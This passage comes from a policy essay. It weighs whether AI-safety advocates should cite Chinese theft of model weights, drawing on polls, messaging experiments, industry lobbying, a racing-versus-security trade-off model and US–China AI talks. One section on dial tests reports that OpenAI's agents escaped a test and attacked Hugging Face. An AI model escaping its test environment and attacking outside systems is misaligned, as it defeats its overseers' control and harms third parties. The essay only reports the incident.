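Support was lowest when the question named China, but that question also included an objection, and respondents had just answered a similar question without one. The June 2026 question, which named no country, is a closer match because it also included an objection. It got six points more support, barely more than the two polls' combined margin of error of about 5.5 points, and public opinion had 17 months to change between the polls. These polls can't rule out a small benefit from naming China, but a large one would be surprising.

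Naming China might still help with Republicans. In June 2026, 71% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats supported the security requirements, but with about 350 people in each party, a gap of less than roughly ten points is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap was bigger on a proposal aimed directly at China. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports a June 18 poll of 1,023 likely voters in which 77% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats supported the MATCH Act, which would make allies match American limits on selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China.

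### Who pays for the polls

The AI Policy Institute has described its role as helping to "gauge and shape" public opinion, and says it wants to pressure lawmakers to act. That doesn't make its numbers false, but whoever pays for a poll chooses the questions, the possible answers and which results to send to journalists.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which endorsed the bill for an NSA playbook, polled 2,076 registered voters in February 2025 for its *National Tracking Poll* (2025). Respondents read that China's latest models had caught up with American ones, then chose among three statements. China's advances were a threat to national security according to 47% and a threat to the economy according to 30%, while the remaining 23% said they were not concerned. The introduction had given respondents a reason to worry, and they had no option to say they were only slightly concerned.

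Groups with other interests also get poll results that support their positions. Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that a coalition of actors, musicians and writers commissioned a poll in which AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than American technological leadership over China. An advocate quoting a poll to a skeptical Senate staffer would do better to choose one whose sponsor had no stake in the result or would have preferred a different result.

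### A worked example: what a 19-point gap means

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings, and was lowest for testing AI models for national security risks. An opponent of the China argument might conclude that national security is the least persuasive reason to regulate AI.

Chance alone almost certainly didn't produce the gap. A random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of error of about 3.1 points. The institute gives 4.2, the margin for a random sample of about 540 people, presumably because it weighted some answers more heavily than others to match the electorate.

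The same 1,007 people seem to have answered both questions, so the margin of error for the difference between the two results depends on how many people gave different answers to each. That margin is somewhere between 3 and 6.5 points, far smaller than the 19-point gap. If two separate groups of 1,007 had answered, it would be the square root of 4.2² + 4.2², or about 5.9 points.

These margins assume random sampling, but the institute recruited people who had signed up to take online surveys. It says YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results.

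The harder problem is that the two questions were about different policies.

| | The 59% question | The 78% question |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Government experts test advanced models before release | Companies must meet safety and security standards |
| Choice offered | Support or oppose, after hearing both sides | These standards, or no regulation of developers |
| Dangers named | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks | Bioweapons, AI evading human control |
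| Foreign country named | None | None |

Any of these differences could have caused the gap. Some people may distrust government testers, and others may have picked standards only because the alternative was no regulation. Since neither question mentioned China or theft, the gap is not evidence for or against the China-theft argument.

Two questions about data centers in the same poll show how much support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. When the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, 57% chose to ban new ones from their community, compared with 38% when the alternative was data centers with AI guardrails. That gap is also 19 points, although the pollsters worded the ban identically and gave no new reason for it.

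The institute writes that it used "split-sample experiments", which would mean that different people saw different wordings of a question. But detailed tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026) show that all 1,007 respondents answered the 78% question, and the published questionnaire doesn't limit the 59% question to a smaller group. The 19-point difference is therefore between answers to two separate questions.

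To measure how naming China affects people's answers, the institute could ask about one policy and randomly give half its respondents a version that mentions China. With 1,007 people, the margin of error for the difference between the halves would be about 8.4 points, too wide to detect a modest effect. Cutting it to 4 points would take about 4,400 people. That is a large poll, but a movement that wants to change federal law should be able to afford it.

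The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that works on marriage and family, came closer to a direct comparison when it polled 1,000 Americans with YouGov on May 7, 2026. The institute's *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 88% of voters wanted AI systems evaluated for their effect on national security, and 87% for their effect on children and families. Voters evidently don't need a national security reason to support testing, but because almost everyone agreed with both versions, the poll can't show which reason is stronger.

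### Choosing between safety and beating China

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In RAND's spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at least 6 out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about China leading at least 6 out of 10 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025).

People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but they were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND suggests worry about a Chinese lead comes from attitudes to China in general rather than fears about AI. If so, an advocate may be able to alarm someone about China without first explaining what model weights are, which would help in a short meeting.

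Support for American leadership in AI looks weaker when people can say how much they care about it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important, and another 34% somewhat important. It also found that 36% thought China was ahead in AI, while 12% thought the United States was. Some voters may therefore wonder why China would steal American models.

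Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a nationally representative Gallup survey that made people choose between safety and speed. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. The survey's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank devoted to American technological competitiveness, so the result is hard to dismiss as one that safety advocates paid for. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

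Gallup's question did not mention China, but the polling firm Change Research asked one that did in a survey of 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026. As Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favored the rules than opposed them. In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Voters seem to want both safety and an American lead, but to prioritize safety if they can't have both.

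How highly voters rank concerns about China can depend on what the poll compares them with. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) describes an AI Policy Institute poll of nearly 1,000 people in July 2024. Respondents favored keeping Americans safe from AI over staying ahead of China by 15 points. The pollsters then offered a choice between secure models that China couldn't get and less secure ones that might protect free speech, and respondents favored keeping AI from China by 43 points. An advocate who quoted only one of these results could mislead people about how much voters worry about China.

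America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same people the same question twice. At first, 19% preferred policies that allowed rapid AI development and 66% preferred limits. After questions about China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% favored developing AI as quickly as possible and 50% favored limits. This is the clearest sign in any of these polls that talk of China changes people's views, and the shift was toward faster development. But the poll had no comparison group that skipped the questions about China, and some respondents may have given the answer they thought the pollsters expected.

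Voters who want to stay ahead of China don't necessarily want fewer rules. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute asked people how they would keep the American lead, and 45% chose export controls and security requirements to hold China back, 25% chose subsidies and lighter regulation, and 30% were unsure. In June 2026, even when told that adversaries like China might carry on without restrictions, 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards, while 26% were opposed.

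*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, by RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), examines whether worry about China is linked to whom people would trust to run advanced AI. More than half of those who chose one of the options preferred a partnership, either between countries or between government and business. People more worried about China leaned toward the US government. Each extra point on the worry scale was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing it rather than "none of the above", after accounting for factors such as age, income and support for American leadership. Worry about China was not clearly linked to support for a partnership between countries. These are correlations from a single survey, so they can't show what would happen if an advocate made someone more worried.

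### Experiments on the message itself

No published experiment appears to have tested the argument about Chinese theft by randomly varying who participants are told might steal a model's weights. The closest one tested messages about an AI arms race.

In the experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, every respondent read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. Some then read one of three short news articles, assigned at random. One quoted a senior White House security official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

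The article about staying ahead of China and the one with Hawking's appeal to humanity barely changed readers' views. The Hawking result is a reason to doubt critics who want advocates to replace the national threat with a human one. Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect. It reduced support for more US investment in military AI by 27%.

The comparison group had also read about the arms race, so the experiment can't show what happens when people hear about Chinese competition for the first time. It also predates ChatGPT, DeepSeek's rise and most of the debate about model weights. An article about theft might work better than one about investment, since people may resent a thief more than a competitor.

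Newer experiments have focused on the rules rather than the reasons for them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge packages of rules whose features vary at random. This design can show which features people like, but researchers would also have to vary the stated reason for a rule to learn whether people like it more when it is meant to stop China.

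### Dial tests after the Hugging Face attack

The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, with a revised script for the second.

The July script cited warnings of catastrophe from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and said people no longer dismissed the danger as fearmongering.

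Conservatives took the new script seriously, even though it described an American company's AI escaping and had no Chinese thief. This matters because one reason to lead with China is that uncontrolled AI sounds like science fiction to conservatives. They also became grudgingly willing to accept regulation, though they preferred specific measures to the general idea.

Engagious found that conservatives worried more than liberals about other countries, especially China, obtaining AI chips and using them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. However, Engagious asked about chips, and none of the six policies it tested would have required developers to secure their weights.

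Engagious can't be sure that the Hugging Face story made the difference, because it had also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that AI risk can sound like a Hollywood plot. The summary gives no dial scores or number of participants, so readers can't check the size of the effect. The groups had already supported all six policies in July, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the story changed people's beliefs about the danger more than their support for the policies.

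### Do legislators respond to the same arguments?

Members of Congress care about voters' opinions, but they may also be thinking about a committee chair, a local employer or a classified briefing. A message may therefore persuade voters but not legislators, or the reverse.

The best evidence on legislators comes from the states. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* describes an experiment in which researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others only described the think tank. The stories included one about growing competition between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

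The researchers measured engagement by counting who clicked on the material, or registered for or attended a webinar. According to an extract in The Living Library, offices that received a story were 30% more likely to engage than those that received only the description. Expert information worked just as well. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the researchers' own account, adds that arguments about ethical harm engaged offices in both parties as much as arguments about economic competitiveness did.

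This counts against the view that politicians, or at least Republicans, will listen only to arguments about rivals. But a click shows attention rather than agreement, state legislators don't run foreign policy, and the story was about competition rather than theft.

Local officials' support for regulating AI has grown without any campaign about China. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The researchers can't prove that it caused the change, but officials seem able to change their minds quickly when they can see what AI does.

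National security officials are closer to the people advocates meet in Washington. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 current and former officials and other experts between April 30 and July 15, 2026, just before news of the Hugging Face attack. Respondents included retired generals and former senior National Security Council staff. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that over half thought the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI had already reached or exceeded the level they found acceptable. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that respondents also leaned toward caution when balancing speed against safety.

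However, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the survey. Also, 93% of the respondents had worked on AI policy, and people who choose that work may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. The survey measured what officials believed and did not test which argument would get them to support a security rule.

Safety groups could test that themselves in Congress. They could randomly divide the 535 members' offices into two groups, offer one a briefing on Chinese theft of model weights and the other a briefing on theft by anyone, and count how many in each group accept. If about a fifth of offices accepted, a difference of less than seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. A test that small would miss a slight advantage for the China argument, but it should detect one big enough to justify building a campaign around it.

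## Whether the argument strengthens the case for racing China

An argument about China that wins votes for securing model weights may also win votes for a faster American AI program. Suppose an advocate persuades a senator that the United States would be in grave danger if China got the most powerful AI first. If a company lobbyist later asks the same senator to oppose a safety bill, the advocate has already made the hard part of the lobbyist's case, and the lobbyist need only add that the bill would slow American companies down.

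### One premise, two conclusions

The safety advocate and the lobbyist both rely on the premise that China must not win the AI race. The advocate adds that China might catch up by stealing model weights, and concludes that developers need better security. The lobbyist adds that rules slow AI development, and concludes that Congress should get rid of them. A senator can believe both claims, but the conclusions conflict because serious security slows development too. Congress faced this conflict in section 1513 of the defense act, which tells the Pentagon to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

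Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* why safety advocates should fear the conclusion that the United States should race China. A race would leave less time to learn how to control superintelligent AI and would draw money and people away from that work. It would also encourage secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. They doubt that the United States would necessarily win, and they think a race could make war more likely, partly because states have sometimes attacked a rival that seemed about to gain a decisive advantage.

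The threat of theft complicates the case for racing. If Chinese spies can copy whatever an American company builds, building it sooner mostly means that China gets it sooner. An advocate could therefore use the threat to argue for going slower until the models are secure. But an advocate who talks about China winning, as Aschenbrenner did, risks strengthening the case for racing, because that is a reason to hurry whether or not China steals the models.

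### How companies have used the premise

Technology companies were citing competition with China to seek government money and oppose restrictions years before most advocates talked about model weights. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

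The article draws on a then-forthcoming paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues. The paper is now out as a preprint, *When the Chips Are Down*, dated April 28, 2026, though Rendall and colleagues still listed it as unpublished in October.

Two of the measures that industry figures attacked by citing competition with China would have helped secure model weights. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed that Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order, which had required developers to report how they protected their weights.

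It is hard to show that the China argument decided either the veto of SB 1047 or the repeal of Biden's order. Governor Newsom gave other reasons for his veto. Trump had promised the repeal before DeepSeek released R1, so Sacks was defending a decision Trump had already made.

Other companies used the premise more broadly. Transformer found that OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, Meta spent over $85 million on the American Edge Project, a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favor regulating AI change their position when he brings up China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings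 and the Governance of AI* (2026) found that industry witnesses in Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 often invoked rivalry between countries, and that some senators took up the theme.

Companies disagree about how America should beat China. Anthropic argues that it requires tighter limits on chip sales, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Because the goal of beating China can justify either position, an advocate who appeals to it has little control over what a legislator will do with the argument.

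Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has also funded many AI safety groups. But the article criticizes that side of the dispute too. It lists RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Coefficient Giving has also funded, among the organizations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race.

### The order that Trump postponed

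A clearer test came in May 2026, when Trump was about to sign the order that let developers volunteer their models for government testing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". Sacks, who had left his White House post, had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on fears that voluntary reviews could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and let China take the lead.

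The industry was divided over the reviews. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favored them, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). News reports named Elon Musk among those who had raised concerns, but PYMNTS reported that he publicly denied pressing for the delay.

Twelve days later, Trump signed a version with a shorter review period. China may have been only his public explanation. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source saying that Trump "just hates regulation". But he evidently expected the explanation to sound reasonable, even though the order was voluntary.

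### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover and that he expected the government to work through contracts with AI companies.

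One commissioner told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI, but the commission's nearly 800-page report contained no evidence of this. The commissioners also didn't mention AI safety in their recommendations. They adopted the premise that China was racing without the worry about losing control of AI that had first made many safety advocates think about a lead over China.

Some effective altruists blamed themselves, because Aschenbrenner came from their movement and had published *Situational Awareness* five months earlier. Ben_West, who started an EA Forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's influence, had once thought it silly and self-important to keep quiet about AI's power for fear of an arms race, since defense leaders would never listen to "random internet charity nerds". One participant said they had spent the day in tears after reading the commission's report.

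Others denied that the movement was responsible, arguing that the commission had ignored most effective altruists' belief that arms races are bad and misaligned AI is the bigger danger. In another thread, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a participant compared blaming the whole movement for Aschenbrenner to blaming the physicists of the 1930s for the atomic bomb.

The participants also disagreed about whether earlier work on chip export controls had helped the case for racing China. The commenter Habryka thought it had, because advocates had argued for the controls mainly as a way to beat China. Another commenter, Dicentra, replied that some supporters had liked the controls because they slowed China without speeding up the United States. Dicentra's distinction also applies to weight security, which can preserve a lead without making anyone go faster.

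The evidence about influence on the commission is thin. One participant skimmed the list of witnesses and found only one organization close to the movement, CSET, whose two pieces of testimony did not clearly call for a race. David Mathers searched the report and found no mention of Aschenbrenner. This does not rule out his influence, since commissioners can absorb an idea without naming its author. But the commission's job is to look for threats from China, and it could easily have reached the same conclusion without him.

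### A worked trade-off

Some simple arithmetic shows how much extra racing an advocate could accept in exchange for better security. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an American developer is 6 months ahead of its Chinese rivals and would spend half of that lead on safety work, as Aschenbrenner hoped. If nobody steals its model, it gets 3 months for safety. If someone does, the lead disappears and it gets none. The expected safety time is therefore:

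lead × chance of no theft × share of the lead spent on safety

Suppose a developer has a six-month lead over its Chinese competitors, would spend half of it on safety, and would lose all of it if its model weights were stolen. With a 50% chance of theft, the expected time spent on safety is 6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.5 months. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 20%, the expected time rises to 6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 2.4 months. But the campaign for better security may also have frightened the developer, or the officials who oversee it, into spending less of the lead on safety.

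| Outcome of the campaign | Chance of theft | Share spent on safety | Expected safety time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 50% | 50% | 1.5 months |
| Wins security, adds no fear | 20% | 50% | 2.4 months |
| Wins security, adds some fear | 20% | 40% | 1.9 months |
| Wins security, adds more fear | 20% | 31% | 1.5 months |
| Wins security, adds a lot of fear | 20% | 25% | 1.2 months |
| Wins no security, adds some fear | 50% | 40% | 1.2 months |

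The gain disappears if fear cuts the share below about 31%. Advocates in Washington have reason to worry about the last row, because a campaign can frighten people without securing anything. The campaign there for an NSA playbook ended in a law that requires only guidance.

Comparing the China argument with no campaign at all also makes it look better than it should, because an advocate could argue from criminals, insiders and runaway AI instead. If that campaign had a 60% chance of achieving the same security and added no fear, the developer's expected time spent on safety would be 0.6 × 2.4 + 0.4 × 1.5, or about 2 months. Even if the China argument were certain to achieve that security, it would do better only if the developer still spent at least 43% of its lead on safety.

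Nobody knows the real numbers, and the model leaves out a lot. It treats theft as all or nothing, although a thief also needs chips to make full use of stolen weights. It leaves out the time that security takes. If strict security shortened the developer's lead by a month, the expected safety time with no added fear would fall from 2.4 months to 2. It also leaves out competition from other American companies. A developer that is six months ahead of China but two weeks ahead of an American competitor may not feel free to spend three months on safety, however well it guards its weights.

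Fear could also change the lead by prompting China to speed up or by damaging talks that might have slowed both sides. But a developer that no longer expects its model to be stolen might use more of its lead for safety work. The analytical model also measures only time, so it leaves out the harm a criminal could do with a stolen AI model. A month of safety work may also achieve very little.

In the conservative poll, the closest thing to a measurement of the feared effect, questions about China cut support for limits on AI by about a quarter. That is less than the three-eighths fall at which the model breaks even. But the poll measured what voters said a few minutes later, so it is only weak evidence of what a developer or a president would do.

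### Do safety rules cost enough to lose a race?

The trade-off would matter less if safety measures barely reduced the American lead over China. The blogger Scott Alexander argues roughly this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated in 2025 that the United States had ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which he took to mean a lead of one to two years. He then asked how much of that lead the safety bills in California and New York would use up.

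He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests AI models, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumed that a company would spend $25 million on the same work and at least $25 billion to train a model like GPT-6, so the tests would add 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the figure closer to 1%. He added another 1% for the next round of proposals, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these would reduce the American advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

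If the lead shrinks in proportion to the logarithm of that advantage, Alexander's 2% shortens it by three to six days. By contrast, he cited an estimate that allowing sales of advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage to about twofold, which would remove roughly 70% of the lead. He pointed out that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, favored such sales. The US government has since let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government is not consistently racing.

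Alexander also thought that safety rules might help America stay ahead. He praised California's SB 53 for making companies disclose how they secure their weights. He wrote that safety advocates "actually want to win the race" because they understand what a dictatorship could do with superintelligence.

Rohit Krishnan argued in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that Alexander had measured the wrong effect of regulation. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in its legal department, but Krishnan thought they slowed the business by much more than 2.5% because everyone else has to wait for them. He added that rules tend to accumulate and that talented young researchers may avoid companies with a lot of compliance work. He also thought Alexander relied too heavily on China's apparent lack of interest in superintelligence, since Beijing can redirect money very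 quickly if it changes its mind.

Krishnan listed five uncertainties, including how fast AI improves and how quickly China catches up, and gave each four possible values, for a total of 1,024 possible futures. He did not claim that safety rules would lead to losing the race, and Alexander's argument holds in some of these futures. A small delay does little harm if AI improves gradually, but even a month matters if the race is close and the first country to build superintelligence wins everything.

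The Facebook example makes hidden drawbacks plausible but does not show how large they are. A developer slowed 5% by friction for two years would lose about five weeks. That loss would matter a great deal to a company with a three-month lead and hardly at all to one with a two-year lead. Krishnan's objection has therefore grown stronger as Chinese models have caught up.

It also applies more strongly to SL5 than to the bills they were discussing, which mostly require companies to disclose and test. By the same logarithmic rule, a 20% increase in cost, roughly what OpenAI's monitoring added in computing power, would shorten Alexander's lead by one to two months. Isolated buildings and staff vetting would add the kind of waiting Krishnan described. Krishnan agreed that companies could improve their security, but he saw no sign that Chinese progress currently depended on espionage or stolen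 weights. If he is right, better security would do less to preserve the lead than Alexander hoped.

Alexander accepted the idea of a race only for the sake of argument, but the debate then turned to how many days each rule would set America back. Advocates can defend security on those terms because it also protects America's lead. Outside audits and whistleblower protections are harder to defend that way, because they are meant to make AI safer whether or not America is ahead.

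### How much do advocates' words matter?

Advocates can reply that the race would go on without them. Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and sees money and physics as the only real constraints on either. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, found that state actors and policy pundits had largely shaped talk of an AI cold war. Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to build better models, regardless of what people in Washington say.

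Some people doubt that even what the companies say matters much. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, the speaker Edelman denied that competition with China drives most US policy. He thought people focus on it because it is simpler than the economic reality.

Companies also have far more to spend on spreading the idea of a race. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million that AI developers and leading investors and executives donated to political groups before the 2026 midterms. That total includes money from Anthropic, which has asked for some regulation. However, advocates now spend substantial sums too. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million through AI-focused super PACs, compared with $27.9 million from the groups that opposed them.

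People with ties to the safety movement have also had influence from inside the government. Transformer cites reporting that traced the 2022 chip controls partly to Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford before working in the White House. But the advocates who helped make concern about the misuse of advanced AI respectable did not control how that concern changed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an early concern about misuse by anyone turned into a concern about China in particular, and how officials came to pair slowing China with helping American companies reach AGI.

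In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI safety organizations as well as companies of using a supposed arms race to justify lower safety standards for military AI. The accusation is too broad, since groups such as PauseAI want both the United States and China to stop racing. It fits better when a safety group endorses faster military adoption of AI to keep America ahead.

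An advocate who says their words don't affect the race also has to explain why those words would affect security. One reasonable answer is that a few congressional staff members can add a security requirement to a defense bill that few people will read, while the race depends on hundreds of billions of dollars and the decisions of two governments. A small group might therefore influence the requirement without noticeably changing the race.

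That answer works better for an advocate who talks privately to a few staff members about a specific rule than for someone who publishes a widely read essay about the free world's survival. A warning from a safety researcher may also carry more weight than one from a chip company, because the researcher seems to have less to gain. Safety researchers have reason to be careful about how they use that credibility, since Sears found that governments preoccupied with their rivals tend to neglect common dangers.

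In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) discusses China without calling for a race. She warns that "us versus them" talk gives Beijing a reason to speed up, but she also calls secure weights the most critical factor in keeping America's advantage. She thinks whether China catches up depends far more on its talent and the openness of AI research than on rhetoric. Advocates who share her view could tell a senator that they want model weights secured but oppose faster development. If a lobbyist then quoted them to argue against a safety bill, they could object publicly.

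## What espionage accusations do to US–China talks on AI safety

Critics also worry that the China-theft argument could discourage talks on AI safety. Chinese officials may see little point in discussing shared dangers with a government that calls them thieves, and American officials may not want to be seen negotiating with a country they accuse of stealing. Both governments have had several chances to leave talks since 2024, so comparing the dates of the accusations and the talks offers a rough check on this worry.

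### Talks and accusations since 2024

| Date | Official talks | US accusations |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | | Prosecutors charge Linwei Ding with stealing Google's trade secrets |
| May 2024 | First official AI talks, in Geneva | |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| February–April 2025 | | Prosecutors add espionage charges against Ding; a House committee accuses DeepSeek of unlawful distillation |
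| January 2026 | | A jury convicts Ding |
| April 2026 | | The White House accuses Chinese actors of distillation on an industrial scale |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start an AI dialogue | |
| September 8, 2026 | | The FBI, NSA and CISA publish their advisory on distillation |
| September 20–26, 2026 | Talks in New York, then a summit that sets up a dialogue and an incident channel | |
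| October 2026 | | The US sanctions five Chinese entities with ties to Ding |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | |

None of these accusations concerned stolen weights, and most of the later ones were about distillation. They came from prosecutors, security agencies and legislators, whose statements matter far more in Beijing than what safety groups tell Senate staff.

The Geneva meeting took place two months after prosecutors charged Ding, but a dispute over chips, rather than spying, spoiled it. Roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours, according to The Japan Times (2024). *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that four people who attended were disappointed. The Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and soon turned to export controls. American officials had said beforehand that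 US policies would not be up for negotiation, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024).

After the agreement on nuclear weapons that November, the two governments held no official AI dialogue for well over a year. Several accusations were made during this period, the only real stall on record, but the stall began with the change of president. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but they took a more laissez-faire view and didn't seem interested.

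In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of copying American models through distillation, but did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. Within weeks, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Officials attributed the change to alarm in both capitals over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

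September is the best test of how accusations affect the talks, because the accusation arrived while officials were preparing to meet. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported on September 4 that the talks were close. The advisory followed four days later and went further than the April memo, saying that the distillation was "likely with Chinese government awareness" (quoted in ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

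China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on it. In the same statement, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry said it was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" on AI. On September 16, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Curi and Caputo (*Scoop*, 2026) that the United States was open to discussing shared risks. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York four days later.

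The summit that followed produced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions of them, which are nearly identical, although the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

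Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 despite the October sanctions. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

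### Did the talks narrow?

Talks can become less useful even if they continue. National security and technology officials led the American side in Geneva, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). By 2026, Treasury and trade officials were in charge. Experts at Fudan University in Shanghai expected this to pull the AI dialogue toward trade issues such as export controls. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end of its account of the New York meeting.

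The Fudan experts said the change was practical because the trade teams already met often and had a stable way of working, though anyone who wanted the two governments to discuss runaway AI might reasonably call it a narrowing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that Geneva had failed to bring meaningful progress, whereas the trade teams' 2026 talks at least created a way to stay in touch. Bessent also expected these talks to cover both open and closed models, which is a broad agenda. There is no clear sign from the dates that an accusation narrowed the agenda.

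### Why the dates cannot settle the matter

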